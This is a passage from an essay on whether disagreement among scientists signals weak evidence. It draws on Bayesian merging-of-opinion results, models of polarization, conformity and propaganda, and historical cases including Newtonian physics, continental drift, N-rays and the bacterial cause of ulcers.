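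There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 study by Marks and colleagues, in which participants were less willing to trust people with a good record on a task if they believed those people had different political views. Zollman describes laboratory experiments that confirm parts of some models and contradict others. In one, groups whose members each heard from only some of the others made more accurate estimates than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, although the standard opinion-averaging model predicts that full communication is among the best arrangements. He concludes that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested.

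To estimate a real false-alarm rate from the polarization model, an observer would need to know how strongly researchers in a particular field discount their opponents' data, how far apart their views were at the start, and how often the sceptics run their own tests. She could look for signs of each, for instance by checking whether papers on one side cite and use measurements from the other.

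## Splits from different readings of the data and from conformity

Researchers who trust all of each other's measurements can still be divided, either because they disagree about what the measurements indicate or because they follow the people around them against their own judgement. The strength of the evidence affects these two kinds of split differently, so an observer needs to know which kind she is looking at.

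### Why shared data should end disagreement

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different opinions and then watch the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible, their forecasts of future data will come to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, says informally that rational people who are not too opinionated will agree once they have enough data in common.

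QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, states the condition exactly. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two people assign to every possible stream of data. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. If the reverse also holds, both people can expect their forecasts to merge.

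The lecture simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent. The coin actually lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. Their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ somewhat about the long run. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover a coin with one fixed bias, because both people gave that exact bias a probability of zero, but a related theorem does.)

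People's forecasts may not merge if they rule out each other's views. Suppose one battery researcher is certain that exactly 60 per cent of coated cells survive, and another is certain that exactly 40 per cent do. Either rate could produce any finite run of results, so no experiment strictly contradicts either researcher. But each gives probability zero to the long-run survival rate the other expects, and neither forecast ever changes.

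### The same results read in opposite ways

The theorem is about forecasts of data. Two people can agree completely in their forecasts and still disagree about which theory is true.

Suppose some old cells click when the battery researchers charge them quickly. One researcher thinks the clicks come from particles breaking up. She expects a cell to click 75 per cent of the time if the crack theory is true and 25 per cent of the time if the film theory is true. For her, each click therefore favours the crack theory by 3 to 1, and each silent cell favours the film theory by 3 to 1. Her colleague thinks the clicks come from a thick film peeling off the electrode, so he reads both results the opposite way.

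They start at even odds and test 20 cells together. Fifteen click and five stay silent. Each silent cell cancels a clicking one, which leaves ten clicks that each triple the odds. She now favours the crack theory by about 59,000 to 1 (3 to the tenth power), and he favours the film theory by the same amount.

This example satisfies the theorem's condition. Before they began, the two researchers agreed on the probability of every possible sequence of clicks and silences, and they still do. Both give the next cell about a 75 per cent chance of clicking, she because she thinks the cells are full of cracks and he because he thinks they have thick films.

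The split can last even if both researchers admit that they might be misreading the clicks. Suppose each gives their own reading a 90 per cent chance of being right and the other's a 10 per cent chance. After the same 20 cells, her odds are about 9 to 1 for the crack theory and his are about 9 to 1 against it. Another thousand cells with the same proportion of clicks would not change these odds, because the clicks cannot show which reading is correct. The researchers would need a different experiment to find that out, such as charging cells that have no film.

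It is therefore hard to say how strong the evidence from the 20 cells is. The evidence is overwhelming for someone who knows which researcher's reading is right, but for an outsider who thinks the two readings equally likely, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A split of this kind shows that people disagree about how the data bear on the theory, but reveals little about how much data they have.

### Simulated scientists who see all the data

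*Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) simulates communities with this kind of disagreement. Everyone sees every result and accepts it as correct, but people differ over how diagnostic it is of a true hypothesis, H.

In each round, the community receives a batch of n results, of which k are positive. Each scientist updates by Bayes' rule:

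new odds on H = old odds × [x^k (1 − x)^(n − k)] / [q^k (1 − q)^(n − k)]

Here q is the probability of a positive result if H is false. Everyone knows its value, which is at least 0.55. The actual probability of a positive result if H is true is 0.5, but each scientist has their own estimate of it, x. The program draws the initial values of x at random from between 0.5 − λ and 0.5 + λ. Everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 in H.

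After updating, each scientist discusses how to read the results, but only with colleagues whose x is within φ of her own and whose credence in H is within ε of hers. She replaces her x with the average of theirs and her own, then reassesses all the data so far. The run ends when everyone's credence is above 0.99 or below 0.01, or after 5,000 rounds.

A scientist can expect to reach the truth from the data only if her x lies between 1 − q and q. Suppose half of all old cells swell if the crack theory is true and 70 per cent swell if the film theory is true, so q is 0.7. Of three battery researchers with x values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, only the second has an x between 0.3 and 0.7. In this example, φ is 0.35 and ε is 0.3.

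If they test four cells and two swell, the middle researcher's credence in the crack theory rises to 0.59, and the other two fall to 0.37. The gap of 0.22 is small enough for the middle researcher to talk to both. Those two do not talk to each other, because their values of x are 0.6 apart. After averaging, the three values of x are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, all now inside the range that leads to the truth.

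If the three researchers test ten cells before talking and five swell, the middle researcher is at 0.71 and the other two are at 0.20. The gap of 0.50 is too wide, so none of them talk and all three keep their original readings. If half of the next 90 cells also swell, the middle researcher favours the crack theory by about 6,000 to 1, and each of the others favours the film theory by about 800,000 to 1.

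Michelini and colleagues found the same pattern in larger communities. When φ was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the initial readings were widely spread, bigger batches made correct agreement less common. Most of the drop came as batches grew from 5 to 25 results. Outside that range of φ, batch size made little difference. Scientists who would discuss readings only with people very close to their own view learned little from each other whatever the batch size, and scientists who would talk to almost anyone corrected each other even after large batches.

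But communities using small batches sometimes took longer to agree. Small batches also made agreement on the wrong answer more likely when the initial readings varied widely and people listened only to those with similar credences.

Across all settings, 78 per cent of runs ended in correct agreement. Agreement on the wrong answer was rare in almost all settings, so most of the remaining runs ended in polarization, a term Michelini and colleagues apply even to runs with a single holdout, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations. The spread of initial readings, λ, mattered most. When it was below 0.2, the community almost always agreed on the truth.

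In the model, evidence can be stronger because each result is more informative (higher q) or because there are more results of the same quality (larger batches). Raising q made splits less common, but larger batches made them more common in the middle range of φ. A split in a community in that range might therefore be a reason to think that its members had gathered a lot of data before they discussed how to interpret it.

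These findings rest on the favourable assumption that the average of the initial readings is about right. Discussion usually helps because it moves people towards that average. In a field where most people misread the data in the same direction, discussion could spread the mistake. Michelini and colleagues leave that case for later work. They suggest that scientists hold conferences on how to interpret the evidence and become less confident when they find that their peers disagree. They do not recommend smaller studies, which would be worse for other reasons.

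### Evidence against the pull of colleagues' choices

The scientists in that model care only about the truth. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, studied scientists who also want to choose the same theory as their colleagues. In a large community, opinion settles where

m = tanh(βh + βJm)

Here m is the average choice. It is 1 if everyone chooses the crack theory, −1 if everyone chooses the film theory and 0 if the community divides evenly. h measures how much better the crack theory does by the scientists' own criteria, and J measures how much they want to match their colleagues. β is larger the less individual assessments vary. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

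The product βh determines how scientists would split if they ignored each other's choices, although h is not a likelihood ratio. J would then be zero, and m would equal tanh(βh). A βh of 0.21 would make m about 0.21, so about 60 per cent of scientists would choose the crack theory.

When βJ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the majority favours whichever theory is better by the community's criteria. A nearly even split then indicates that the members consider the theories about equally good. For example, if βJ is 0.5 and the laboratory divides 55 to 45, βh is only about 0.05.

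When βJ is above 1, the community can settle on either theory unless one is sufficiently better. If βJ is 1.5 and neither theory is better, m settles at 0.86 or −0.86, so 93 per cent choose one theory and 7 per cent the other. Early chance events can decide which theory the majority chooses.

Suppose the laboratory has settled on the film theory, and evidence for the crack theory then accumulates. When βh reaches 0.20, 82 per cent of the laboratory still choose the film theory. At just under 0.21, a film majority is no longer stable, and opinion shifts until 96 per cent choose the crack theory. The table gives the equivalent figures for other levels of social pressure, calculated from the equation.

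| Social pressure, βJ | Majority's share when neither theory is better | βh at which a film majority becomes impossible | Share who would choose the crack theory on their own at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 0.06 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.21 | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.53 | 74% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1.30 | 93% |

In all these states, the laboratory has a consensus with some dissent. Brock and Durlauf represent a lasting split by dividing the community into two schools, whose members can care more about agreeing with their own school than with the other. If members do not care at all about agreeing with the other school, each school behaves like a separate community, and the two can settle on different theories even though they assess the evidence in the same way.

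If a split between such schools persists, the evidence can be only so strong relative to social pressure. If βJ within each school is 1.5, the film school can hold out only while βh is below about 0.21. This limit is lower if the schools pay some attention to each other, and it falls to about 0.04 if the pressure to match the other school is 0.2 on the same scale.

An observer can use this limit only by knowing how strong the pressure to conform is. If βJ could be as high as 3, the split is compatible with evidence that would persuade 93 per cent of scientists who judged for themselves. But at any given level of pressure, strong enough evidence will end the split. In the models of discounting, very distrustful communities stay split however strong the evidence becomes, because the sceptics ignore it.

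The model also provides another possible answer to Laudan's question about how agreement can return quickly after a long dispute. Evidence may accumulate for years with little effect, until a small addition ends the old theory's majority. Brock and Durlauf suggest that Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse influenced the acceptance of relativity so much partly because physicists already knew about other anomalies, including Mercury's orbit. Once most scientists prefer the better theory, conformity can help it, because others join them in order to match the majority.

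Brock and Durlauf treat all conformity as unscientific, although a scientist may have good reason to give weight to what her colleagues think. They also leave out funding and the ability to publish. They doubt that social factors have any general effect on scientific progress and recommend studying individual cases carefully.

### Acting against one's own beliefs

Brock and Durlauf's equation describes scientists' choices but not what they privately believe. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor model the two separately, using the Bala and Goyal framework. Apart from her own results, a researcher sees only those of her neighbours in a network. For each option, she adds the success rate she expects to a reward for conformity:

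value of an option = expected success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other)

Suppose a battery researcher believes that the new coating keeps 60 per cent of cells healthy and the old one 50 per cent. Three of her neighbours use the old coating and one uses the new. If k is 0.1, the new coating is worth 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 to her and the old one 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. So she uses the old coating even though she believes the new one is better, and her neighbours get no data about the new coating from her.

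Even if she were certain of the ten-point advantage, she would still use the old coating, because with these neighbours she would switch only if the advantage were more than 40 points. In this model, then, a split can persist when the evidence is conclusive but shows only a small difference.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated randomly connected groups of ten, in which the better option succeeded 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Without conformity, 96 per cent of groups agreed on the better option. With k, the strength of conformity, at 0.1, the whole group used the better option in 55 per cent of runs and the worse one in 44 per cent, and the group polarized in the other 1 per cent. With k at 1, everyone used the same option in 99 per cent of runs, but everyone also believed it was the better one in only about 16 per cent.

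Polarization was rare because it requires cliques. If everyone is connected to everyone, they all face the same pressure and see the same results, so a division does not last. Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated two tight groups with a single link between them. When k was large enough, 25 to 50 per cent of these communities polarized. The person at the link could learn from the other group that its option was better but did not switch, so she never produced the data that might have persuaded her own group. These communities polarized more often when the options were hard to tell apart and each round produced little data, so such a split is some evidence that the results were weak.

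Every member of a clique can even use the worse option while privately knowing that it is worse. An observer would see two groups with different practices and might conclude that they held different theories, although nobody disagreed about the facts. These divisions survive if people occasionally act on their own beliefs regardless of their neighbours, but become less likely the more often people do so.

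### A public divided from scientists who agree

Outsiders sometimes see a dispute where the research community has none. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented how American tobacco companies worked from December 1953 to create doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. In 1954 the companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to tobacco.

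Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added such a campaign to the Bala and Goyal framework. Policy makers in the model run no tests. They start out sceptical of the better option and update on the results of some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and sends the policy makers only those that favour the worse option. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists. In many settings, all the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

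Suppose 100 scientists each test the new battery coating on ten cells, and 60 per cent of coated cells survive. By chance, about 17 of the studies will have more failures than survivals. The 100 studies together will have about 200 more survivals than failures, which is overwhelming evidence for the crack theory. But the 17 on their own will have about 47 more failures than survivals.

A company that sells the old coating sends those 17 studies to a minister. If she also reads 30 studies chosen at random, those 30 will have about 60 more survivals than failures. Adding the company's studies reduces the difference to 13, which still favours the crack theory by about 200 to 1. If she reads only 20 random studies, the combined total has 7 more failures than survivals, and she will favour the film theory by about 17 to 1. As in the main version of the model, she counts a study twice if it reaches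 her by both routes. Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist was less effective without this double counting, but the overall pattern was the same.

More scientists can make the minister's position worse. If 200 scientists run such studies and she still reads 30, the company has about 34 misleading studies to send her, and she will favour the film theory by nearly a million to 1. Larger studies protect her, because if each scientist tested 100 cells, only about 2 studies in 100 would find more failures than survivals.

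A propagandist who pays for research can exploit small studies in the same way. With 1,000 coated cells, the company could run 1,000 studies of one cell each and publish only the 400 or so failures. One study of all 1,000 cells would almost certainly favour the new coating and leave the company with nothing to publish.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, and the policy makers took longer to accept the better option. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and according to Oreskes and Conway the tobacco industry used this rule to get its preferred research on the air.

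A public controversy is therefore poor evidence that scientists are divided. A propagandist needs some genuine results to share, so the controversy may show that individual studies are small or that the effect is hard to detect, but the studies may still be conclusive together. A real split among scientists can also leave the public worse off when misleading results influence policy makers more than scientists do, because each further year of debate gives the propagandist more such results to share.

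### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanism behind a particular split can be hard to identify, even with a good historical record. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis began requiring students at a Vienna maternity clinic to wash their hands. About 10 per cent of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever. The death rate then fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice.

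Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity helped keep these doctors from changing their practice. They acknowledge that the doctors may also have thought the theory too improbable to accept on this evidence, because it did not fit their beliefs about disease, or they may have dismissed Semmelweis's data because they thought he was a quack. Michelini and colleagues use the case as an example of different readings of the data, since Semmelweis thought the fall in deaths was highly diagnostic and his colleagues did not. The doctors would be expected to reject hand washing under all these explanations, so a historian has to look for other signs to tell them apart. The table lists some for each of the main mechanisms.

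| Mechanism | What it implies about the evidence | Sign that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive assessment | It is unclear whether the theory meets the community's criteria | Before the split, people who later take different sides describe the result as unclear |
| Different starting credences or thresholds | It may be moderate or strong, but not strong enough to satisfy everyone | Both sides give similar likelihood ratios when asked |
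| News that is still spreading | Little | The division shrinks without new results |
| Distrust of the other side's data | It may be overwhelming in total | Each side relies on its own data, and the sceptics have not run the disputed test |
| Opposite readings of shared data | It may be plentiful, but people dispute its connection to the theory | Both sides cite the same results, and disagree about what the theory predicts |
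| Conformity within schools or cliques | Its strength, or the size of the advantage it shows, is limited relative to social pressure | Anonymous answers differ from public positions |
| Selective sharing with the public | Individual studies may be weak although the total is strong | A survey finds that researchers agree, and the studies in the news are an unrepresentative sample |

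## Historical splits that test the inference

Historians have documented some disputes well enough for an observer to look for these signs, including those over Newtonian and Cartesian physics, continental drift, Blondlot's N-rays, and the cause of ulcers. In each case, the relevant evidence is what people had at the time, because there may have been little evidence for a theory that later proved right when researchers first disagreed about it.

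### Newtonians and Cartesians

René Descartes taught that matter fills all of space and that whirlpools of fine matter, called vortices, carry the planets round the sun. In 1687 Isaac Newton argued in the *Principia* that every body attracts every other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but he offered no cause for this attraction. eCampusOntario's *Newtonian Worldview*, a later chapter of the scientonomy textbook, says that the community split around 1700, with Britain accepting Newton's system and the Continent accepting Descartes's, and that the two communities merged around 1740.

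Scientonomists count this as a necessary split, not as the result of an inconclusive assessment. According to eCampusOntario, both systems met the vague requirement that a theory seem intuitive, because each derived many results from a few easily grasped axioms. If so, an observer in 1720 would have been wrong to infer from the split that one of the assessments had been inconclusive.

Newton's theory probably did not meet the requirement in France, however. *French Newtonianism* (Iliffe 2025) describes how French physicists and astronomers took attraction to mean that bodies act on each other across empty space, which they saw as a return to medieval philosophy. Action at a distance troubled even Newton, as the scientonomy textbook acknowledges, and he looked in vain for a mechanical cause. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz both rejected attraction, but they also thought that Descartes's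 vortices were incompatible with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Two of the best judges on the Continent therefore found a serious fault in each system, so it seems unlikely that both were clear successes. A scientonomist could reply that only the axioms had to be intuitive, but the French objected to the law of gravitation, which was one of Newton's axioms.

Another possibility is that the two sides had different standards. An early French reviewer of the *Principia* praised Newton's geometry but denied that it had any bearing on physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voltaire*, by the historian J. B. Shank, explains that few people questioned Newton's mathematical law. Critics such as Leibniz denied that a law describing how bodies move is an explanation if it doesn't give the cause. Newton's followers thought a description was enough if the facts supported it. On this reading,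 the theory satisfied one standard and failed the other. Both assessments were conclusive, but the split was not a necessary one, because a necessary split requires a shared method.

Barseghyan offers his historical claims about such cases as illustrations of his theorems and leaves it to professional historians to establish whether the claims are right.

### The shape of the Earth

The two systems came to be associated with different shapes of the Earth. Newton argued that it is flattened at the poles. Part of his evidence was a French observation that a pendulum had to be shorter to beat seconds in Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, which implied that gravity is weaker in Cayenne. The Cassini family of astronomers had been surveying France since the 1670s, and their measurements implied that the Earth is stretched towards the poles. Voltaire joked that the Earth was shaped like a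 melon in Paris and flattened in London, in a passage that the Victorian historian William Whewell quotes.

Iliffe calls the Cassinis' results apparently robust evidence, and they stood for over half a century. The best measurements available to a French astronomer in 1720 contradicted Newton on this point, so one who doubted Newton was not ignoring the data.

To settle the matter, the French Academy of Sciences sent two expeditions to measure a degree of latitude, the distance one must travel north or south for the stars to rise or sink by one degree. If the Earth is flattened at the poles, its surface curves less there, so a degree is longer. One expedition left for Peru in 1735. The other, under the mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis, left for Lapland in 1736. In August 1737 Maupertuis reported that a degree in Lapland was longer than a degree at Paris.

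Most scientists took the Lapland result as decisive, but the Cassinis' supporters did not, and they had some reason to be suspicious. Maupertuis had already published a book in favour of Newton. Iliffe's *Ce que Newton connut sans sortir de chez lui* mentions that his team also used new instruments built in London. Two of the doubters, Dortous de Mairan and Nicolas Fréret, tried to get contrary data from Jesuits in China. In 1740 Maupertuis published a new figure for the degree near Paris, and according to the Linda Hall Library, Cassini found it even more objectionable than the Lapland result.

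The opposition faded around 1744, about seven years after the Lapland result. The Peru team's measurements showed that a degree near the equator was shorter than one at Paris, and a third-generation Cassini published a correction to his father's and grandfather's survey. The episode resembles the models of distrust, in which sceptics who ignore the other side's data can still learn from their own.

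The Earth's shape was an indirect test of attraction, because Huygens had also predicted a flattened Earth, on different grounds. Suppose the probability of finding a longer degree of latitude in the north was 0.95 if Newton was right and 0.05 if the Earth was stretched, as the Cassinis thought. The Lapland result would then favour Newton over the Cassinis by 19 to 1. But if a mechanical theory like Huygens's also gave the result a probability of 0.95, the likelihood ratio between that theory and Newton's would be 1. The direction of the difference could therefore refute the Cassinis' stretched Earth without showing that bodies attract each other across empty space.

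The textbook attributes the merger to a change of method. It argues that by then both communities had come to expect a new theory to make unexpected predictions that observers could confirm, and the flattened Earth was such a prediction. On this account, the French accepted Newton's theory by a stricter standard than the one used when the split began.

Agreement did not mean that the evidence was complete. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut, who had been to Lapland with Maupertuis, proposed adding a term to the inverse-square law to account for the Moon's motion. He withdrew it in 1749 after finding that the original law was sufficient. For two years one of the leading experts doubted the exact form of the law, but French astronomers as a group did not return to vortices, so an observer who relied on splits to detect doubt would have missed his. Clairaut later used the law to predict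 that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun within a month of mid-April 1759, and it made its closest pass on 13 March.

### Whether France had a Cartesian bloc

Historians also dispute whether there was ever a Cartesian community for the Newtonians to split from. Shank argues in *The Newton Wars and the Beginning of the French Enlightenment* (2008) that Newtonianism triumphed in France through an accident of particular events, not as the natural result of Newton's work. Shank writes in the encyclopedia that Voltaire and the mathematician Émilie du Châtelet campaigned in the 1730s against "an imagined monolith called French Academic Cartesianism". By 1750 many people believed that such campaigners had converted France from Cartesianism to Newtonianism.

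French researchers accepted some of Newton's work long before 1740. According to Iliffe, they had largely accepted his theory of light and colours by the early 1720s. Followers of the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche rejected attraction but valued Newton's way of describing nature through measurable forces. Whewell records that the Chevalier de Louville applied a central force to the solar system in a 1720 memoir for the Academy.

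In an earlier dispute, over light, Newton claimed that a prism separates white light into colours that a second prism cannot change. Edmé Mariotte, a skilled French experimenter, tried to confirm this and failed, and his book of 1681 helped turn French opinion against the theory for almost thirty years. In 1715 a French delegation, which included Louville, watched the experiments succeed in London, and Mairan repeated them in France in 1716 and 1717. The French had doubted the theory because of an apparently competent failed replication, not because they refused to look at the evidence, and their doubt was reasonable until someone learned how to do the experiment properly. Mairan later resisted the Lapland result, so a person could be an early convert on one question and a late one on another.

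In *Standing colossus*, a review of a later book by Shank, the philosopher Marius Stan (2019) disputes Shank's claim that the French took Newton's mathematics and ignored the rest of his physics. Stan argues that they "combatted Newton early and resolutely" by defending vortices in principle and by deriving predictions to compete with Newton's. Pierre Varignon, for example, spent years calculating how planets would move through a medium that resisted them. Such calculations could help decide between the two systems, since a space full of matter might slow the planets down. Joseph Privat de Molières completed a whole system of vortex physics as late as 1742.

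Stan's examples show that opposition to attraction was serious and widespread, but not that the opponents shared a single theory, since Malebranche, Huygens and Privat de Molières explained the heavens differently. It is safest to say that most British natural philosophers accepted universal attraction by the 1720s and most French ones did not, though opinion within France varied and depended on the question. The split over attraction was real but less tidy than the textbook version, and different standards explain how it began better than two clear successes do.

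### Continental drift before the 1960s

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, to similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists thought continents stayed where they were, and many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

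Wegener's theory of continental drift had weaknesses. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that these forces were far too small. Wegener also relied on longitude measurements that indicated Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, which later measurements did not confirm.

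Opinion differed by region. The theory had the most support among geologists who knew the southern continents, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa, and it had some prominent supporters in the Alps. British geologists were divided. Most American geologists rejected it. Several did so at a 1926 symposium in New York, where one critic complained that Wegener had searched the literature for facts that suited him.

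One explanation for the split is that geologists in different places knew different evidence. Suppose each independent match between African and South American rocks favours drift by 3 to 1, and every geologist starts with odds of 1 to 50 on drift. A geologist who has studied five matches arrives at odds of 243 to 50, a credence of about 0.83. A colleague in Boston who knows of only two arrives at 9 to 50, or about 0.15, though both apply the same standard and neither makes a mistake. The Harvard geologist Reginald Daly, who visited South Africa in 1922 and became one of the few prominent American supporters of drift, seems to fit this explanation.

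Many American geologists could have read the evidence from the Southern Hemisphere. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for du Toit to compare the rocks of South America with those of South Africa and published his results in 1927, but they persuaded few American geologists. Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), argues that the main obstacle was American geologists' view of how to do geology. They expected researchers to collect facts first and weigh several hypotheses against them, so Wegener's advocacy of one theory looked like bad science. Drift also conflicted with the account of how the crust floats that American surveyors had used successfully for years.

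Oreskes does not think the lack of a mechanism explains the rejection of continental drift. Scientists had accepted the ice ages before they agreed on the cause. And by the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a possible mechanism for drift, by which slow currents in the Earth's interior could carry the continents. But Holmes regarded this as speculation, and scientists could reasonably give a theory without a tested cause a lower starting credence than its rivals.

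In *Social Empiricism* (2001), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues instead that disagreement was appropriate for the community as a whole, because continental drift and its rivals each explained some things that the others could not. She holds that where geologists worked, their training and the data they found most vivid influenced which side they took. On her view, an observer in 1930 who inferred from the disagreement that the evidence was inconclusive would have been right, even if no individual geologist felt undecided.

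Agreement came with new kinds of data. In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks indicated that Europe and North America had moved relative to each other. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews predicted that if new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the floor on either side of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. Surveys in 1965 and 1966 showed such stripes very clearly, and most geologists, including most Americans, accepted that continents move within a few years.

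This speed suggests that the earlier evidence had been much weaker. But it doesn't rule out Oreskes's explanation, because the new evidence consisted of instrument readings and a confirmed prediction, which American critics valued more than comparisons of rocks and fossils. Both explanations are probably partly right. The theorem from scientonomy doesn't clearly apply, since it assumes one community with one method, and geologists in Johannesburg and Washington may not have formed such a community.

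### N-rays

Blondlot announced the rays in 1903 and named them after Nancy, the city where he worked. Their only visible effect was to make a small spark or a faintly glowing screen slightly brighter, and observers judged the change by eye in a dark room. Dozens of researchers, most of them French, soon reported seeing the effect. Some claimed that nerves and muscles gave off the rays.

Prominent physicists in Britain and Germany could not see the effect. The division only partly followed national lines, because some physicists in Paris, including Paul Langevin and Jean Perrin, also doubted the effect. Both sides expected an experiment to work when competent people repeated it. Blondlot's supporters also said that the eye needed practice, which gave them a reply to every failure.

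This reply made the failures much weaker evidence against N-rays. Suppose a competent physicist would fail to see real N-rays half the time. Each failure then counts 2 to 1 against the rays, and ten independent failures count about 1,000 to 1. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that real N-rays would be visible only after training that none of the ten has had, the ten failures together count at most 5 to 1. Until the summer of 1904, an outsider had confident reports from one group and failures from another, and no good way to choose between them.

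In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy. Blondlot showed him how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and read out the positions at which the screen brightened. Wood removed the prism in the dark, but the readings continued as before, although there should have been no spectrum without it. He described this in a letter to *Nature* that month. Readings of real rays would almost certainly have changed when the prism was removed, but there was no reason for them to change if they came from Blondlot's expectations. An untrained eye could not explain the result, because the observer was Blondlot himself.

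Belief in the rays collapsed within months outside Nancy. *Revue scientifique* asked scientists about the rays that autumn and printed many doubtful replies. By the end of 1905, hardly anyone outside Nancy was publishing in support of them. The French Academy still gave Blondlot a large prize in December 1904, though officially for his work as a whole. In 1906 he declined a test of whether he could tell sealed boxes that gave off the rays from boxes that did not, and he seems never to have given up his belief.

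The research community was divided for about a year and a half while the evidence conflicted, and for perhaps a few months to a year after it became decisive. An observer who took the division as a sign of inconclusive evidence would have been right in the spring of 1904 but wrong a year later. By then, though, the believers were a small group around one laboratory, so the disagreement was closer to dissent than to a split. French researchers saw the rays because they expected to, and deference to an eminent compatriot probably helps explain why so many did.

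### Ulcers and bacteria

The ulcer case tests the opposite inference, that agreement shows the evidence is strong. For decades almost all doctors agreed, wrongly, that bacteria did not cause ulcers.

In 1940 the American researchers Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported spiral bacteria in more than a third of the surgically removed stomachs they examined. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer published a far larger study, in which he sampled the stomach lining of 1,180 people and found no such bacteria. He concluded that earlier researchers had probably seen bacteria from the mouth. Most specialists, who already blamed excess acid for ulcers, regarded the question as closed. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but journals would not publish his results and a disciplinary committee fined him.

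Palmer found no bacteria in 1,180 people, but he used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had used silver, which shows them well. Palmer's result looked overwhelming because, if a third of people carried the bacteria and his method could detect them, the chance of finding none in so many people was effectively zero. But suppose a reader in 1954 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the method could not reveal the bacteria at all. The result would then favour their absence by only 5 to 1. Finding none in just ten samples would have given almost the same ratio, 4.7 to 1, because testing another 1,170 with the same method could not show whether the method worked.

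Researchers could have discovered this weakness at the time, since both papers described their stains. Zollman uses the case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) to illustrate how one misleading result can lead a whole community to stop testing a good theory. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) argue that the bacterial theory was already worth pursuing in the 1950s. The doctors could still have been right not to accept it, because nobody had yet shown that the bacteria, even if present, caused ulcers.

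Marshall and Warren, the two Australians who revived the theory, grew the bacterium in 1982 and reported in 1984 that they had found it in almost all their patients with ulcers. Many specialists were unconvinced. They had some reason to be, because the association did not show that the bacteria caused the ulcers, and bacteria might simply settle in damaged tissue. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer.

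Stronger evidence came from trials in which doctors killed the bacteria and waited to see whether the ulcers returned. In a trial that Enno Hentschel and colleagues published in 1993, ulcers came back within a year in 8 per cent of patients given antibiotics and 86 per cent of those given a placebo. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

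Doctors were therefore most united before 1980, when their view rested on one flawed study and a plausible rival theory, and most divided between 1984 and 1994, while good evidence was accumulating. Anyone who used agreement to measure the evidence would have trusted the field most when it was wrong. The case is still consistent with the laws of scientonomy, which predict unity when a theory clearly fails its assessment, as the bacterial theory probably did by the standards of 1954. A community can find a result conclusive by its own standards even when the evidence is weak.

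### The four cases compared

| Case | Was there a split? | Was the evidence conclusive at the time? | Mechanism that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian and Cartesian physics | Yes, over attraction, although France was not uniform | No, on the Earth's shape, until 1737; the cause of gravity remained unknown | Different standards, then distrust of the Lapland data |
| Continental drift | Partly; supporters were a minority in most places | No, until the 1960s | Different local evidence and different standards |
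| N-rays | Briefly | No, until September 1904; yes afterwards | Conformity and expectation, then news that was still spreading |
| Ulcers and bacteria | No, before the 1980s | It seemed so, but one possible flaw affected the whole study | Reliance on a single shared source of evidence |

In all three cases where the community split, the evidence was unsettled in some important respect for most of the disagreement. The split was most clearly misleading as a sign of weak evidence in the years after the Lapland result and the months after Wood's visit, when a shrinking group held out against evidence that had persuaded most others. New results eventually brought agreement in all three cases, unlike in the simulated communities that stay divided forever whatever the evidence.

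The cases count more against the scientonomists' explanation than against the everyday inference. None of these disputes clearly shows one community, with one method, dividing because it could not tell whether a single new theory met that method's requirements. The N-ray dispute comes closest. In the other two, the people who disagreed seem to have differed in their standards or in the evidence they knew.

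### Why four chosen cases give no error rates

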